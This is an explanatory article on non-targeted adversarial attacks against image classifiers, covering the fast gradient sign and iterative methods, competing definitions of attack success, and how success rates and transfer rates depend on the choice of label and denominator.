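# Non-targeted adversarial attacks on image classifiers: measuring success against clean predictions, true labels and class-by-class damage

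## What a non-targeted attack on an image classifier is

A non-targeted adversarial attack makes a small, deliberate change to an image so that an image classifier gives a different answer, without aiming for any particular one. For example, an attacker might add a pattern too faint for a person to notice to a photograph of a panda, and the classifier then returns "gibbon". Another label, such as "teapot", would have served the attacker equally well. Researchers run such attacks mostly to find out how easily a model breaks, so they need a rule for deciding when an attack has worked. Some count an attack as successful if the model's answer changed, others if the answer is wrong. The two rules give the same result on most images, but not all.

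### Classifiers, test sets and labels

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes in the numbers making up an image and returns one score for each class it covers. A colour photograph 224 pixels on a side holds 150,528 numbers, because every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, and a model with a thousand classes turns those into a thousand scores. A final operation, softmax, usually rescales the scores into positive numbers that add up to one, so they can be read as probabilities. The classifier's answer is the class with the highest score, as the survey *Security Matters* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2018) explains. For an image x, f(x) denotes that class.

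A clean image is one that no attacker has modified, and the clean prediction is the class the model assigns to it, whether right or wrong. The attacked version of the image is x', and the model's prediction for it is f(x').

Researchers judge a classifier on a test set of images kept out of training. Each image has a class attached in advance, called its true label and written y. The best-known test images come from ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million hand-labelled pictures. From 2010, a yearly contest used about 1.2 million of them, in 1,000 classes. Top-5 error is the share of images whose true label is not among the model's five highest-scoring classes. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports that the winners' top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, compared with roughly 5% for a trained human.

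Top-5 error understates how often f(x) is wrong, because f(x) is only the single top class. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports that the top class from Inception v3, a strong network at the time, matched the true label on 78.4% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, so the model got about 10,800 images wrong before any attack. The blog post *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet* describes a classifier with no hidden layers that reached about 3% accuracy, which means it misclassified nearly every clean image.

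Some of these mistakes are errors in the dataset's labels. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had trained annotators recheck the ImageNet validation images, and judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect. A third of the images deserved more than one label, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of the thousand classes. One image labeled "Saharan horned viper" showed a sidewinder, a snake that looks almost the same to non-experts; the annotators traced the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. "True label" therefore means the class the dataset assigns, and a model's prediction can be correct even when it differs from that label.

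### What the attacker may do, and what the attacker wants

Changing the input to a trained model is called evasion, while tampering with its training data is called poisoning. Evasion is older than modern image recognition. Researchers had shown by 2004 that it worked on simple spam filters, and around 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to use gradients to evade neural networks and other models.

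An attacker with no limits could replace the panda with a photograph of a gibbon, which would not reveal a flaw in the classifier. Researchers therefore set a perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. They usually state it as a bound on a norm, a measure of the size of the difference x' − x. The L2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. If an attacker changes one pixel value by 3, another by 4 and leaves the rest alone, the L2 norm is 5 and the L∞ norm is 4.

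The two can differ greatly. Adding 1 to every number in that 224-pixel photograph gives an L∞ norm of 1 and an L2 norm of about 388. The same change to a larger photograph would raise the L2 norm but not the L∞ norm, which Li and colleagues give as a reason many experimenters prefer L∞. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes a 2017 contest between attackers and defenders in which the organisers allowed L∞ budgets of 4, 8, 12 or 16 on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

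Some attacks have no fixed budget and look for the smallest change that succeeds. Attackers with something to gain may ignore limits based on norms altogether. One group of researchers picked out 100 adversarial web pages from 4,600 that a commercial phishing detector had flagged as uncertain. The attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring.

Attackers also differ in how much of the model they can see. With white-box access, the attacker knows the model's structure and all its parameters, so can compute exactly how each pixel affects the output. With query access, the attacker can only submit images and see the labels or scores returned. In a transfer attack, the attacker prepares the image against a different model, then tries it on the real one. This works anywhere from a few percent of the time to nearly always.

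A non-targeted attack, which many authors call untargeted, aims to change the classifier's answer to any other class, whereas a targeted attack aims for one class chosen in advance, such as "gibbon". With a thousand classes, the non-targeted goal is far easier to reach. As a rough indication, in the 2017 contest, where neither kind of attacker could probe the defending models, the best non-targeted entry scored 78%, averaged over the defences and images, and the best targeted entry scored 40%. With only two classes, the goals are the same because there is only one other class. Some non-targeted attacks use a single fixed pattern for every image, called a universal perturbation.

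Definitions of a non-targeted attack are often loose about whether the model's output must be incorrect or only changed. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the March 2025 edition of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)'s official taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, describes the adversarial examples in an untargeted attack as "misclassified to any other incorrect class". A few lines earlier, however, it describes the attacker's task as finding a perturbation that changes the sample's classification label. Kurakin and colleagues, in their account of the contest, require "any incorrect label", while Li and colleagues write the attacker's goal as F(x') ≠ F(x), with no mention of a true label. The difference usually goes unnoticed because most authors have in mind an image that the model classified correctly to start with.

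### One attack, step by step

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method, the easiest non-targeted attack to follow. It needs white-box access and computes gradients by backpropagation, as training does.

Training relies on a loss J(x, y), a number that is small when the model gives label y a high probability and large when it does not. To train a model, an engineer holds the images fixed and adjusts the model's parameters so that the loss goes down. The attacker does the reverse, holding the parameters fixed and adjusting the image so that the loss goes up. The gradient ∇J tells the attacker how. It contains one entry for every number in the image, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that number increases. The attacker keeps only the sign of each entry, plus or minus, and moves every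 number by the full budget ε in that direction:

x' = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y))

Throwing away the size of the entries looks wasteful, but it suits an L∞ budget. Each number may move by up to ε regardless of what the others do, so if the loss were a straight-line function of the image, the attacker could do no better than push every number to its limit in whichever direction helps. For a targeted attack, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) sets out, the attacker puts the target class t into the loss and subtracts the step instead of adding it. (The label in the non-targeted formula need not be the true one either, a choice with consequences of its own.)

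*Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet* has an example small enough to check by hand. The "image" is ten numbers. The classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs class 1 if the total is above zero and class 0 otherwise.

| Input | Weight w | Clean value x | Attacked value x' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | −1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2nd | −1 | −1 | −1.5 |
| 3rd | 1 | 3 | 3.5 |
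| 4th | −1 | −2 | −2.5 |
| 5th | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 6th | −1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 7th | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 8th | 1 | −4 | −3.5 |
| 9th | −1 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 10th | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Score | | −3 | 2 |

The clean score is −3, which the model converts into a 5% probability for class 1, so f(x) = 0. If the true label is also 0, raising the score raises the loss, so the gradient has the same signs as the weights. With ε = 0.5, the attacker adds 0.5 wherever the weight is positive and subtracts 0.5 wherever it is negative. Each of the ten changes adds 0.5 to the score, for a total of 5. The score rises from −3 to 2 and the probability of class 1 rises from 5% to 88%, so f(x') = 1.

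Any ε above 0.3 would have flipped the answer. Random noise of the same size would almost never have done so. If the attacker chose each plus or minus by tossing a coin, only 11 of the 1,024 possible patterns would push the score above zero. The attack works because all ten small changes move the score in the same direction, and with more inputs each change can be smaller. With 10,000 inputs and weights of the same size, changing each input by 0.0003 would move the score by 3. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this is the main reason image classifiers are so easy to fool, since images have a very large number of inputs and neural networks, despite their many layers, behave fairly linearly.

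Their experiments support this, at least for simple models. They trained a two-class linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of them. After a gradient sign step with ε = 0.25, on pixel values from 0 to 1, it misclassified 99%. For such a model, the step is the most damaging change possible within the limit set by ε. For a deep network, it only approximates that change, though often well enough. Their panda-to-gibbon example used GoogLeNet, a large ImageNet network, and changed each pixel value by about the smallest amount that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

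### Taking the step more than once

The approximation gets worse as the step gets longer, because the gradient at the clean image says little about the loss some distance away. The natural remedy is to take a short step, compute the gradient again at the new point, and carry on from there. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio call this the basic iterative method. It starts from x'₀ = x and repeats

x'ₙ₊₁ = Clip(x'ₙ + α · sign(∇J(x'ₙ, y)))

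where α is the length of the short step. "Clip" means that any number which has strayed more than ε from its value in the clean image goes back to the edge of the allowed range. If a pixel value started at 120 and the budget is 8, it can wander between 112 and 128 and no further, however many steps the attacker takes. In their experiments α was 1, on the 0-to-255 scale, and a budget of 8 came with ten steps.

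In the ten-number example, five steps of 0.1 end in exactly the same place as one step of 0.5, because neither the weights nor the signs of the gradient change. The answer flips at the fourth step. On a deep network the signs do change along the way, and following them makes the attack more effective. Kurakin and colleagues reported in 2016 that the single step produced error rates of about 63% to 69% on ordinary ImageNet models for budgets between 2 and 32. The iterative method, at a budget of 16, reduced Inception v3's accuracy to 25.9%, an error rate of about 74%. Projected gradient descent, a popular later variant, is essentially the same procedure started from a random point inside the budget.

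Those error rates include images that the model misclassified before the attack. Suppose the dataset correctly labels a photograph "sidewinder", but the model classifies it as "horned viper", so y is "sidewinder" and f(x) is "horned viper". An attacker who then runs the iterative method could get one of three results. The prediction could stay "horned viper", which is still wrong even though the attack didn't change it. It could become "rock python", a different mistake. Or it could become "sidewinder", in which case the attack has corrected the model. Which of these results count as successful attacks depends on how success is defined.

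## Three labels the attacked prediction can be compared with

Researchers judge an attacked prediction f(x') by comparing it with one of three labels. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts the existing definitions by which label they use. Its scheme needs a function c that gives the true class of every possible image, including altered images that appear in no dataset. For a test image x, c(x) is what the label y is supposed to record. For an altered image x', c(x') is roughly what a careful person would say it shows.

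| Name | The attack succeeds if | Label used for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | f(x') ≠ f(x) | the clean prediction |
| Corrupted instance | f(x') ≠ c(x) | the true class of the original image |
| Error region | f(x') ≠ c(x') | the true class of the altered image |

Under the "corrupted instance" definition, x' is a damaged copy of x, and the classifier should still give it the class of the original. The "error region" is the set of inputs on which f and c disagree, and the attacker tries to push x into it.

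Each criterion gives a risk, the probability that a randomly drawn image x has a successful x' within distance r:

Risk_PC(r) = Pr[some x' within r of x has f(x') ≠ f(x)]

Risk_CI(r) = Pr[some x' within r of x has f(x') ≠ c(x)]

Risk_ER(r) = Pr[some x' within r of x has f(x') ≠ c(x')]

At r = 0 the attacker cannot change the input, so the prediction-change risk is zero and the other two risks equal the model's ordinary error rate. Each criterion also gives a robustness, the average distance from x to the nearest x' that succeeds. Risk and robustness both assume an attacker who finds a successful x' whenever one exists. Real attacks miss some, so the rates that researchers compute from them on a test set need separate definitions.

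### Who used which

Early papers rarely stated which label they compared the attacked prediction with. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which drew wide attention to adversarial examples in deep networks, refers in one place to changing the network's prediction and in another to making the network misclassify an image it had classified correctly. Diochnos and colleagues classify its approach as prediction change. *DeepFool* (2015) explicitly defines its adversarial perturbation as the smallest one that changes the label the network assigns. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) also describes success as a change in the network's estimated label.

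The corrupted-instance criterion has a separate origin. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, link it to 2015 work by Feige and colleagues on learning from corrupted inputs. They also find it in two 2018 papers that draw on robust optimization, one by Madry and colleagues and one by Schmidt and colleagues. Cao and Gong (2017), in *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*, likewise define an untargeted attack against the true label of the original image. The error-region criterion came last; Diochnos and colleagues found it implicit in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), which measures the average distance from a data point to the nearest error.

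Later work has not settled which label to compare with the attacked prediction. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) states that there is no universally agreed definition of adversarial risk. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) measures risk against the original point's label, while *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes the attacked output as "different, incorrect", which combines two separate criteria.

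### When the three agree

Loose wording does little harm as long as two assumptions hold. One is that the model was right to begin with, so f(x) = c(x). The other is that no perturbation within the budget changes the true class, so c(x') = c(x) for every x' the attacker may use. Together they give

f(x) = c(x) = c(x').

All three comparison labels are then the same, so if f(x') differs from one, it differs from all of them, and the altered image counts as a success under every criterion. If the assumptions hold for every image, the three risks are equal, and so are the three robustness values.

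The proof has two parts, each needing only one assumption. Prediction change and corrupted instance agree whenever the model classified the original image correctly, even if the perturbation changes the true class. Corrupted instance and error region agree whenever the perturbation leaves the true class unchanged, even if the model misclassified the original image. Equating prediction change with error region requires both assumptions.

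The corrupted-instance risk is also never lower than the prediction-change risk. The two are equal on images the model originally classified correctly. On images it originally got wrong, a corrupted-instance attack succeeds without changing the image. The gap is therefore the share of images that the model gets wrong and whose prediction no allowed perturbation can change, so it cannot exceed the ordinary error rate. It is at most one percentage point for a digit classifier with 1% error, but could be as much as 21.6 points for Inception v3 on ImageNet. The model's accuracy does not limit the gap between corrupted-instance and error-region risk in this way, because that gap depends on how many images lie within the perturbation budget of another true class.

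### Where they part

The sidewinder that the model classified as a horned viper violates the assumption that the model is initially correct. A perturbation violates the other assumption if it changes what the picture shows. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) describes an example in which changing 20 of the 784 pixels in an image of a handwritten 3 turned it into a 5.

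| Original shows | Altered image shows | Clean prediction | Attacked prediction | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sidewinder | sidewinder | horned viper | horned viper | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| sidewinder | sidewinder | horned viper | rock python | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| sidewinder | sidewinder | horned viper | sidewinder | succeeds | fails | fails |
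| 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 | fails | fails | succeeds |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 | succeeds | succeeds | fails |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 8 | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |

In the snake example, only prediction change counts the repaired image as a success for the attacker and the persistent mistake as a failure. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) point out in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* that a network that always gives the same wrong answer passes the prediction-change test. For example, a program that labels every image "teapot" has a prediction-change risk of zero at any budget, though it is wrong on 99.9% of a test set with a thousand equally common classes.

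In the digit example, where a 3 has been changed into a 5, the error-region criterion can give the opposite result from the other two. If the model still predicts "3", the attack succeeds only under the error-region criterion, because the correct label is now "5". If the model switches to "5", the attack succeeds under the other two criteria, even though the model has classified both images correctly.

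Tramèr and colleagues tested how often a perturbation of permitted size can change the true class of an image in MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. For each of 100 test digits, their program searched for the closest image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and moved the original towards it within the size limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results, and an image counted as changed if at least 70% of them agreed on a label other than the original one. With an L∞ limit of 0.3, on pixel values from 0 to 1, the program changed the digit 21% of the time. With a limit of 0.4, the program changed it 37% of the time and the researcher 88%.

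Those budgets were in common use for MNIST. One model had a mathematical proof that, for 87% of test digits, no perturbation up to 0.4 could change its prediction from the test label. Its predictions matched the original labels on 96% of the program's altered digits, but matched human labels on only about 60% of them and on 12% of the handmade ones. The proof is correct, but it only covers agreement with c(x), the original label, and many of the altered images no longer belonged to that class. Training against attacks made this failure more common. On the 0.3-budget images that had changed class for the human judges, an ordinary network's predictions matched the judges' labels 33% of the time, while those of a network trained to resist perturbations of that size never did.

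An L∞ change of 0.4 is very large for colour photographs, where researchers usually allow a few hundredths. The assumption that an attack leaves the true label unchanged is safer with these smaller changes, but not completely safe. Tramèr and colleagues cite an example in which a change of 16 on the 0-to-255 scale, the largest budget in the 2017 contest, made a cat look like a print on a shower curtain. ImageNet has classes for both cats and shower curtains.

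*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) examines attacked images from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of very small colour pictures in ten classes, at its usual perturbation budget of 8 out of 255. The researchers trained a model that kept 73.71% accuracy under a strong set of attacks and misclassified 2,629 attacked images. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 tried to label those images. The team judged 727 of them invalid because the labelled object was no longer recognisable. In 39% of the invalid images, about 280, most of the human judges chose the same label as the model instead of the original one. The corrupted-instance criterion counts these predictions as errors, but the error-region criterion would not if the judges were right about what the altered pictures showed.

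Only three people judged the images, and all of them were from the team that built the model, so their judgments are limited evidence. The model was also unusually robust, so an attack had to alter the picture in ways that matter to people before the model's answer would change, whereas much fainter patterns can change an ordinary network's answer. The remaining invalid images showed no clear object, so c(x') has no obvious value for them. Tramèr and colleagues put inputs that people cannot label in an extra "garbage class".

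### A perfect classifier

If f equals c on every input, no x' is misclassified, so the error-region risk is zero at every budget, and Diochnos and colleagues set the robustness to infinity. The other two risks can still be large, because a perfect classifier has to change its answer wherever the true class changes, and both prediction change and corrupted instance count that as a successful attack. On the 50 digits altered by hand, a model that always agreed with the human judges would have been counted as fooled 88% of the time.

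In the synthetic data of Gilmer and colleagues, the true class is known exactly because a formula determines it. The points lie on two spheres with the same centre in 500 dimensions, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3, and a point's class is the sphere it lies on. The attack moves a point along its own sphere, so its true class cannot change. One ordinary network made no mistakes on 20 million random points, yet for points on the inner sphere, the nearest error they could find was on average only 0.18 away. Among 10,000 random points on that sphere, the closest two were 1.25 apart.

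A simpler network, trained on a practically unlimited supply of points, learned to separate the spheres perfectly, so its error-region risk is zero. But an attacker with an L2 budget of 0.3 can push any point on the inner sphere out to the outer one, or pull any outer point in, and the network will correctly change its answer. Its prediction-change and corrupted-instance risks at that budget are therefore both 100%. The same network trained on only a million points had errors that an attacker could find, although its estimated error rate on random points was about 1 in 10²⁰. At a budget of 0.3, the perfect network and the flawed one have practically the same prediction-change and corrupted-instance risks.

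### A worked case with strings of bits

Diochnos and colleagues worked out all three measures for a much simpler kind of classifier. The inputs are strings of n bits, all equally likely, and distance is the number of bits the attacker flips. A monotone conjunction is a rule with a list of positions, which answers "yes" if every bit on its list is 1 and "no" otherwise. The truth c is one such rule and the learned classifier f is another. The number of positions on their lists is |c| and |f|. (The original paper writes h for the learned rule.)

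Prediction-change robustness depends on f alone. If all the listed bits are 1, which happens with probability 2^(−|f|), one flip turns the answer to "no". Otherwise the attacker has to flip every listed 0 to a 1, and on average half the listed bits are 0. The average number of flips is therefore

|f|/2 + 2^(−|f|).

Error-region robustness, when f and c differ, is at most 1 + min(|f|, |c|). To see why, take the rule with the shorter list and flip all its 0s to 1s, so that it answers "yes". If the other rule answers "no", one of the two is wrong and the attacker has finished. If it also answers "yes", one more flip, at a position that only the longer list contains, makes it answer "no". (Two different lists of equal length work the same way.)

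With |f| = 10 and |c| = 2, that gives about 5 flips under prediction change and at most 3 under error region. The real gap can be wider, because 3 is only an upper bound. Let c, which gives the true label, require the first two bits to be 1, let f require the first ten, and take a string that begins 1011001010. Both rules output "no". Flipping the second bit changes the true label to "yes", but f still outputs "no", so the attacker has found an error with one flip. Changing f's output would have taken five. Averaged over all strings, the three robustness values for this pair of rules are 5.001 flips for prediction change, 4.001 for corrupted instance and 1.004 for error region.

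The classifier f is wrong on a quarter of all strings, which is why corrupted instance and prediction change differ by a whole flip. Poor accuracy does not explain the distance to the error region, however. Diochnos and colleagues also ran a standard learning algorithm, FIND-S, on strings of 100 bits. It starts with all 100 positions on its list and removes any that is 0 in a training example whose answer is "yes". When the true rule had 20 or more positions, "yes" examples were so rare that the 7,232 training strings almost never included one, and the algorithm nearly always kept its full list. The resulting rule gives "no" for almost every string and is wrong on fewer than one in 10,000. Changing its answer took about 50 flips. Reaching an error took about |c|/2 flips, or 10 when the true rule had 20 positions.

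So a classifier can be right almost every time and still look five times as robust under one definition as under another. The assumption about the true class fails here because ten flips are enough to make the correct answer "yes", but the rule's answer does not change to match. With a second learning algorithm, whose lists were never longer than the true one, the three measures came out close together, so the size of the gap also depends on the learner. These numbers do not apply to photographs. A single bit can decide the true answer in this problem, whereas a single pixel hardly ever does in a photograph, and Diochnos and colleagues say that their bounds do not cover the distributions that produce images.

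### Which one to adopt

Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error region as the default definition because it is the only one of the three that guarantees the altered input is misclassified. They accept that others may have to estimate it using f(x) or c(x), but want to keep the definition separate from the estimation method. Mahloujifar and colleagues adopt the same definition and note that all three coincide in natural settings such as image classification.

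The usual reply is that nobody knows c(x') for images. Wang and colleagues say the error-region definition typically can't be measured because perturbed points come without labels, so they use the corrupted-instance definition instead. Cao and Gong say an attack should count as a success only if people still see the original class and the classifier gives a wrong one. They add that no program can check what people see, so published success rates test only the classifier's answer. *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities* (2020), whose perturbations make large visible changes, describes having people label both the original and the altered image to get the missing information. It also describes the standard alternative, which is to limit the size of the change and accept a small amount of error in the labels.

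The two camps disagree less than it seems. When a formula gives the true class, as with the spheres or the bit strings, the error region is clearly the better definition. On photographs, a corrupted-instance test with a small budget estimates the same thing, but the estimate becomes less accurate as the budget grows. Prediction change is further from the error-region definition, and the reasons for using it are practical.

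Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, took a stricter line and wrote both assumptions into the definition. They introduce a reference classifier g, which for images is human vision, and call a perturbation δ within the budget adversarial only if

f(x) = g(x), g(x + δ) = g(x) and f(x + δ) ≠ g(x).

The sidewinder then drops out whatever the attack does to it, because the model's first answer was an ordinary error. The 3 that became a 5 drops out too. In the formula for risk, with ε as the budget, Suggala and colleagues subtract the ordinary error from the error under attack:

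One measure of risk compares the attacked prediction with the true label and subtracts the error the classifier already makes on the clean image: Risk = E[ max over δ of ( 1{f(x + δ) ≠ g(x)} − 1{f(x) ≠ g(x)} ) ], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and g(x + δ) = g(x). Here f(x) is the classifier's prediction for image x, g(x) is the true label, and δ is a perturbation of size at most ε that leaves the true label unchanged. An image adds to the risk only if the classifier labels the clean version correctly and some allowed perturbation makes it predict a wrong label.

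Here 1{…} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over images. An image the model already got wrong contributes 1 − 1 = 0.

Diochnos and colleagues describe Suggala and colleagues' definition as a hybrid that requires f(x') to differ from both c(x) and c(x'). With two classes, this description is equivalent to the definition, because f(x') can differ from both true labels only if those labels are the same. With ten digits, the two can disagree. If a perturbation turns a 3 into a 5 and the model predicts 8, the prediction differs from both true labels, but Suggala and colleagues would reject the perturbation because the true class changed.

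Suggala and colleagues were responding to several papers that had concluded that a classifier cannot be both accurate and robust, even though people seem to be both. They attributed the conflict to how robustness had been defined. If two nearby images belong to different classes, an accurate classifier has to change its answer between them, and the older definitions count that correct change as a failure. They proved that the conflict disappears under their own definition, provided that g is the most accurate classifier possible. Under the corrupted-instance definition, it disappears only if almost no image lies within the perturbation budget of an image that g puts in a different class.

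They tested this condition on artificial data, two squares of points with a gap of 2 between them. Training against attacks did not reduce accuracy up to a budget of 1, but could reduce it at larger budgets. In 2018 they were unsure whether real benchmarks meet the condition at the usual budgets. The later CIFAR-10 count suggests that a few percent of the images do not meet it at a budget of 8 out of 255.

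## Counting successes: the rates and their denominators

In an experiment, a researcher runs one attack, gets one altered image x' for each test image, and counts the successes. The error-region criterion usually can't be used because nobody has labelled the altered images, so the researcher compares the prediction on x' with either the clean prediction f(x) or the true label y. The researcher also has to choose which images to include in the denominator, and this can change the success rate as much as the choice between f(x) and y does.

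### Five groups of images

Every test image falls into one of five groups, depending on whether the model was right before the attack and what it predicts afterwards. Suppose a test set has 1,000 images and the model classifies 800 of them correctly before the attack.

| Group | Before the attack | After the attack | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | right | right | 200 |
| b | right | wrong | 600 |
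| c | wrong | the same wrong class | 120 |
| d | wrong | another wrong class | 50 |
| e | wrong | right | 30 |

In the sidewinder example, the image belongs in group c if the answer stays "horned viper", in group d if it changes to "rock python", and in group e if it becomes correct.

Three rates are in common use. The fooling rate is the share of all N images whose prediction changes:

Fooling rate = (1/N) Σ 1{f(x') ≠ f(x)} = (b + d + e)/N = 680/1,000 = 68%

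The error rate under attack is the share of all images whose attacked prediction differs from the true label:

Error rate = (1/N) Σ 1{f(x') ≠ y} = (b + c + d)/N = 770/1,000 = 77%

The conditional success rate covers only the images that the model first classified correctly, and is the share of those that it gets wrong under attack:

Conditional success rate = Σ 1{f(x) = y and f(x') ≠ y} / Σ 1{f(x) = y} = b/(a + b) = 600/800 = 75%

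So one attack on one model has a success rate of 68%, 75% or 77%. Groups b and d count towards both the fooling rate and the error rate, so they cancel when one is subtracted from the other:

Error rate − fooling rate = (b + c + d)/N − (b + d + e)/N = (c − e)/N

The gap is the share of images that keep their wrong class minus the share that the attack repairs. Here it is 12% − 3% = 9 percentage points. The 600 images that the attack broke and the 50 that it moved from one wrong class to another do not affect the gap.

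The gap can't exceed the clean error rate, 20% in this example, in either direction. It is 20 points if every initial mistake persists and −20 points if the attack repairs them all. The two rates can be equal even when they count different images. If 75 mistakes had persisted and the attack had repaired another 75, both rates would be 72.5%, but each would include 75 images that the other left out.

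The attack changed the prediction on 75% of the initially correct images, which is the conditional success rate, and on 40% of the initially wrong ones (80 of 200). The fooling rate is the average of these two figures, weighted by the size of each set: 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 40% = 68%. After the attack, 85% of the initially wrong images still had a wrong label, either the original or a new one, so the error rate is 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 85% = 77%. The fooling rate is therefore lower than the conditional success rate if an attack changes wrong predictions less often than correct ones. It would be higher if wrong predictions were easier to change, which is plausible when the model was unsure of them.

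An attack that leaves every image unchanged has a fooling rate and a conditional success rate of zero, but the model's error rate under that attack is still 20%, because it already misclassified 200 images. Readers therefore need the clean error rate as well as the error rate under attack to know how much damage an attack did.

### Leaving out the images that were wrong to begin with

Researchers usually use the conditional rate to separate the attack's effect from the model's ordinary mistakes. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, give this reason for calculating their "attack success rate" only over images that the model classified correctly before the attack. They used 192 trained networks to study whether larger images are easier to attack, and networks with different clean accuracies would otherwise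 have started from different baselines.

They also give a formula that connects the rate to accuracy:

Adversarial accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − conditional success rate)

In the 1,000-image example, the formula gives an accuracy under attack of 80% × 25% = 20%, but the model gives the true label to 230 of the attacked images, or 23%. The attacker altered all 1,000 images and repaired 30 that the model had initially misclassified. The formula is correct for their experiments because they attack only the initially correct images and count all the others as wrong. Applying the formula in reverse to accuracies of 80% and 23% would give a conditional success rate of 71% instead of the actual 75%.

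The same choice affects measures that aren't reported as success rates. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues compare networks by the amount of distortion an attacker needs to reach 90% success. Under their definition, the attacker has to cause errors on 720 of the 800 initially correct images. Reaching a 90% error rate would take only 700 if all 200 initial mistakes persisted, so the model would look slightly easier to attack.

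Conditional rates can mislead when used to compare models, because each model is tested on a different set of images. Suppose a second, weaker model classifies only 500 of the 1,000 images correctly, and the attack breaks 300 of those. Its conditional success rate is 60%, against 75% for the first model, so it looks more robust. But each model still classifies 200 images correctly after the attack. The weaker model's rate may be lower only because it had already misclassified the difficult images, which are often the easiest to attack. Researchers can avoid this by using only images that every model classifies correctly, though the result then describes performance on the easier part of the test set.

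### Transfer attacks: 13% or 32%

A transfer attack involves a source model, which the attacker uses to prepare the image, and a target model. Either may have classified the clean image correctly. Kurakin and colleagues published two sets of figures for the same transfer attacks from their 2016 experiments, one with a filter and one without. The models are long out of date, but the figures still show how much a filter can matter.

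They attacked 1,000 random test images, using one Inception v3 network as the source and a second, trained separately from different random starting values, as the target. The budget was 16 on the 0-to-255 scale. They tried the fast gradient sign method, the basic iterative method, and a variant of the latter called the iterative least-likely-class method. This variant takes repeated small steps towards the class to which the source model gives the lowest probability for the clean image. Although the method aims at a particular class, they counted any wrong answer as a success.

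| Attack | Error rate on the source | Transfer rate to the target | Error rate on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 65% | 56% | 52% |
| Basic iterative | 78% | 46% | 51% |
| Iterative least-likely class | 100% | 13% | 32% |

The error rates cover all 1,000 images. For the transfer rate, Kurakin and colleagues kept only images that the source model classified correctly when clean and incorrectly when attacked, then measured the fraction of those that the target model misclassified. The transfer rate therefore applies to an attacker who tests each altered image on their own model and sends only those that model misclassifies, while the error rates apply to an attacker who alters every available image and sends them all.

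For the least-likely-class attack, most of the difference between 13% and 32% comes from images that were hard to classify even without an attack. Inception v3's clean error was about 22%, so if the sample was typical, the source model classified about 780 of the 1,000 images correctly. The attack fooled the source on practically all of these, so nearly 780 images passed the filter, and 13% of 780 is about 100. The target model made about 320 errors in total, so the other 220 or so must have come almost entirely from images the source had misclassified before the attack. Many of those images would also have been hard for a second network of the same design trained on the same data.

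The top-5 results, which allow the model five guesses, support this explanation. The clean error was 6%, and the same attack had a transfer rate of 8% and an error rate of 12%. With fewer initial mistakes, the gap between the transfer rate and the error rate shrank from 19 points to 4.

With the fast gradient sign method, the transfer rate is instead the higher of the two. The filter lowers the transfer rate by removing images that the source model misclassified before the attack, many of which the target would also misclassify. But it also tends to raise the rate by removing images on which the attack failed against the source, because an attack that fails on one network is less likely to work on a similar one. The least-likely-class attack hardly ever failed against the source, so only the first effect mattered. With the fast gradient sign method, the source model still classified 35% of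 the images correctly, and the second effect was slightly stronger.

The choice of measure also changes how the attacks compare. The fast gradient sign method is more than four times as successful as the least-likely-class method by transfer rate, but only about 1.6 times as successful by error rate, where it is almost equal to the basic iterative method.

The filter depends on the attack, so changing the attack can change the number of images in the denominator. Kurakin and colleagues checked this when they studied larger budgets. As the budget rose from 8 to 16, the number of images passing the filter grew by less than 1%, while the number that also fooled the target grew by more than 20%. The transfer rate therefore rose because more images fooled the target.

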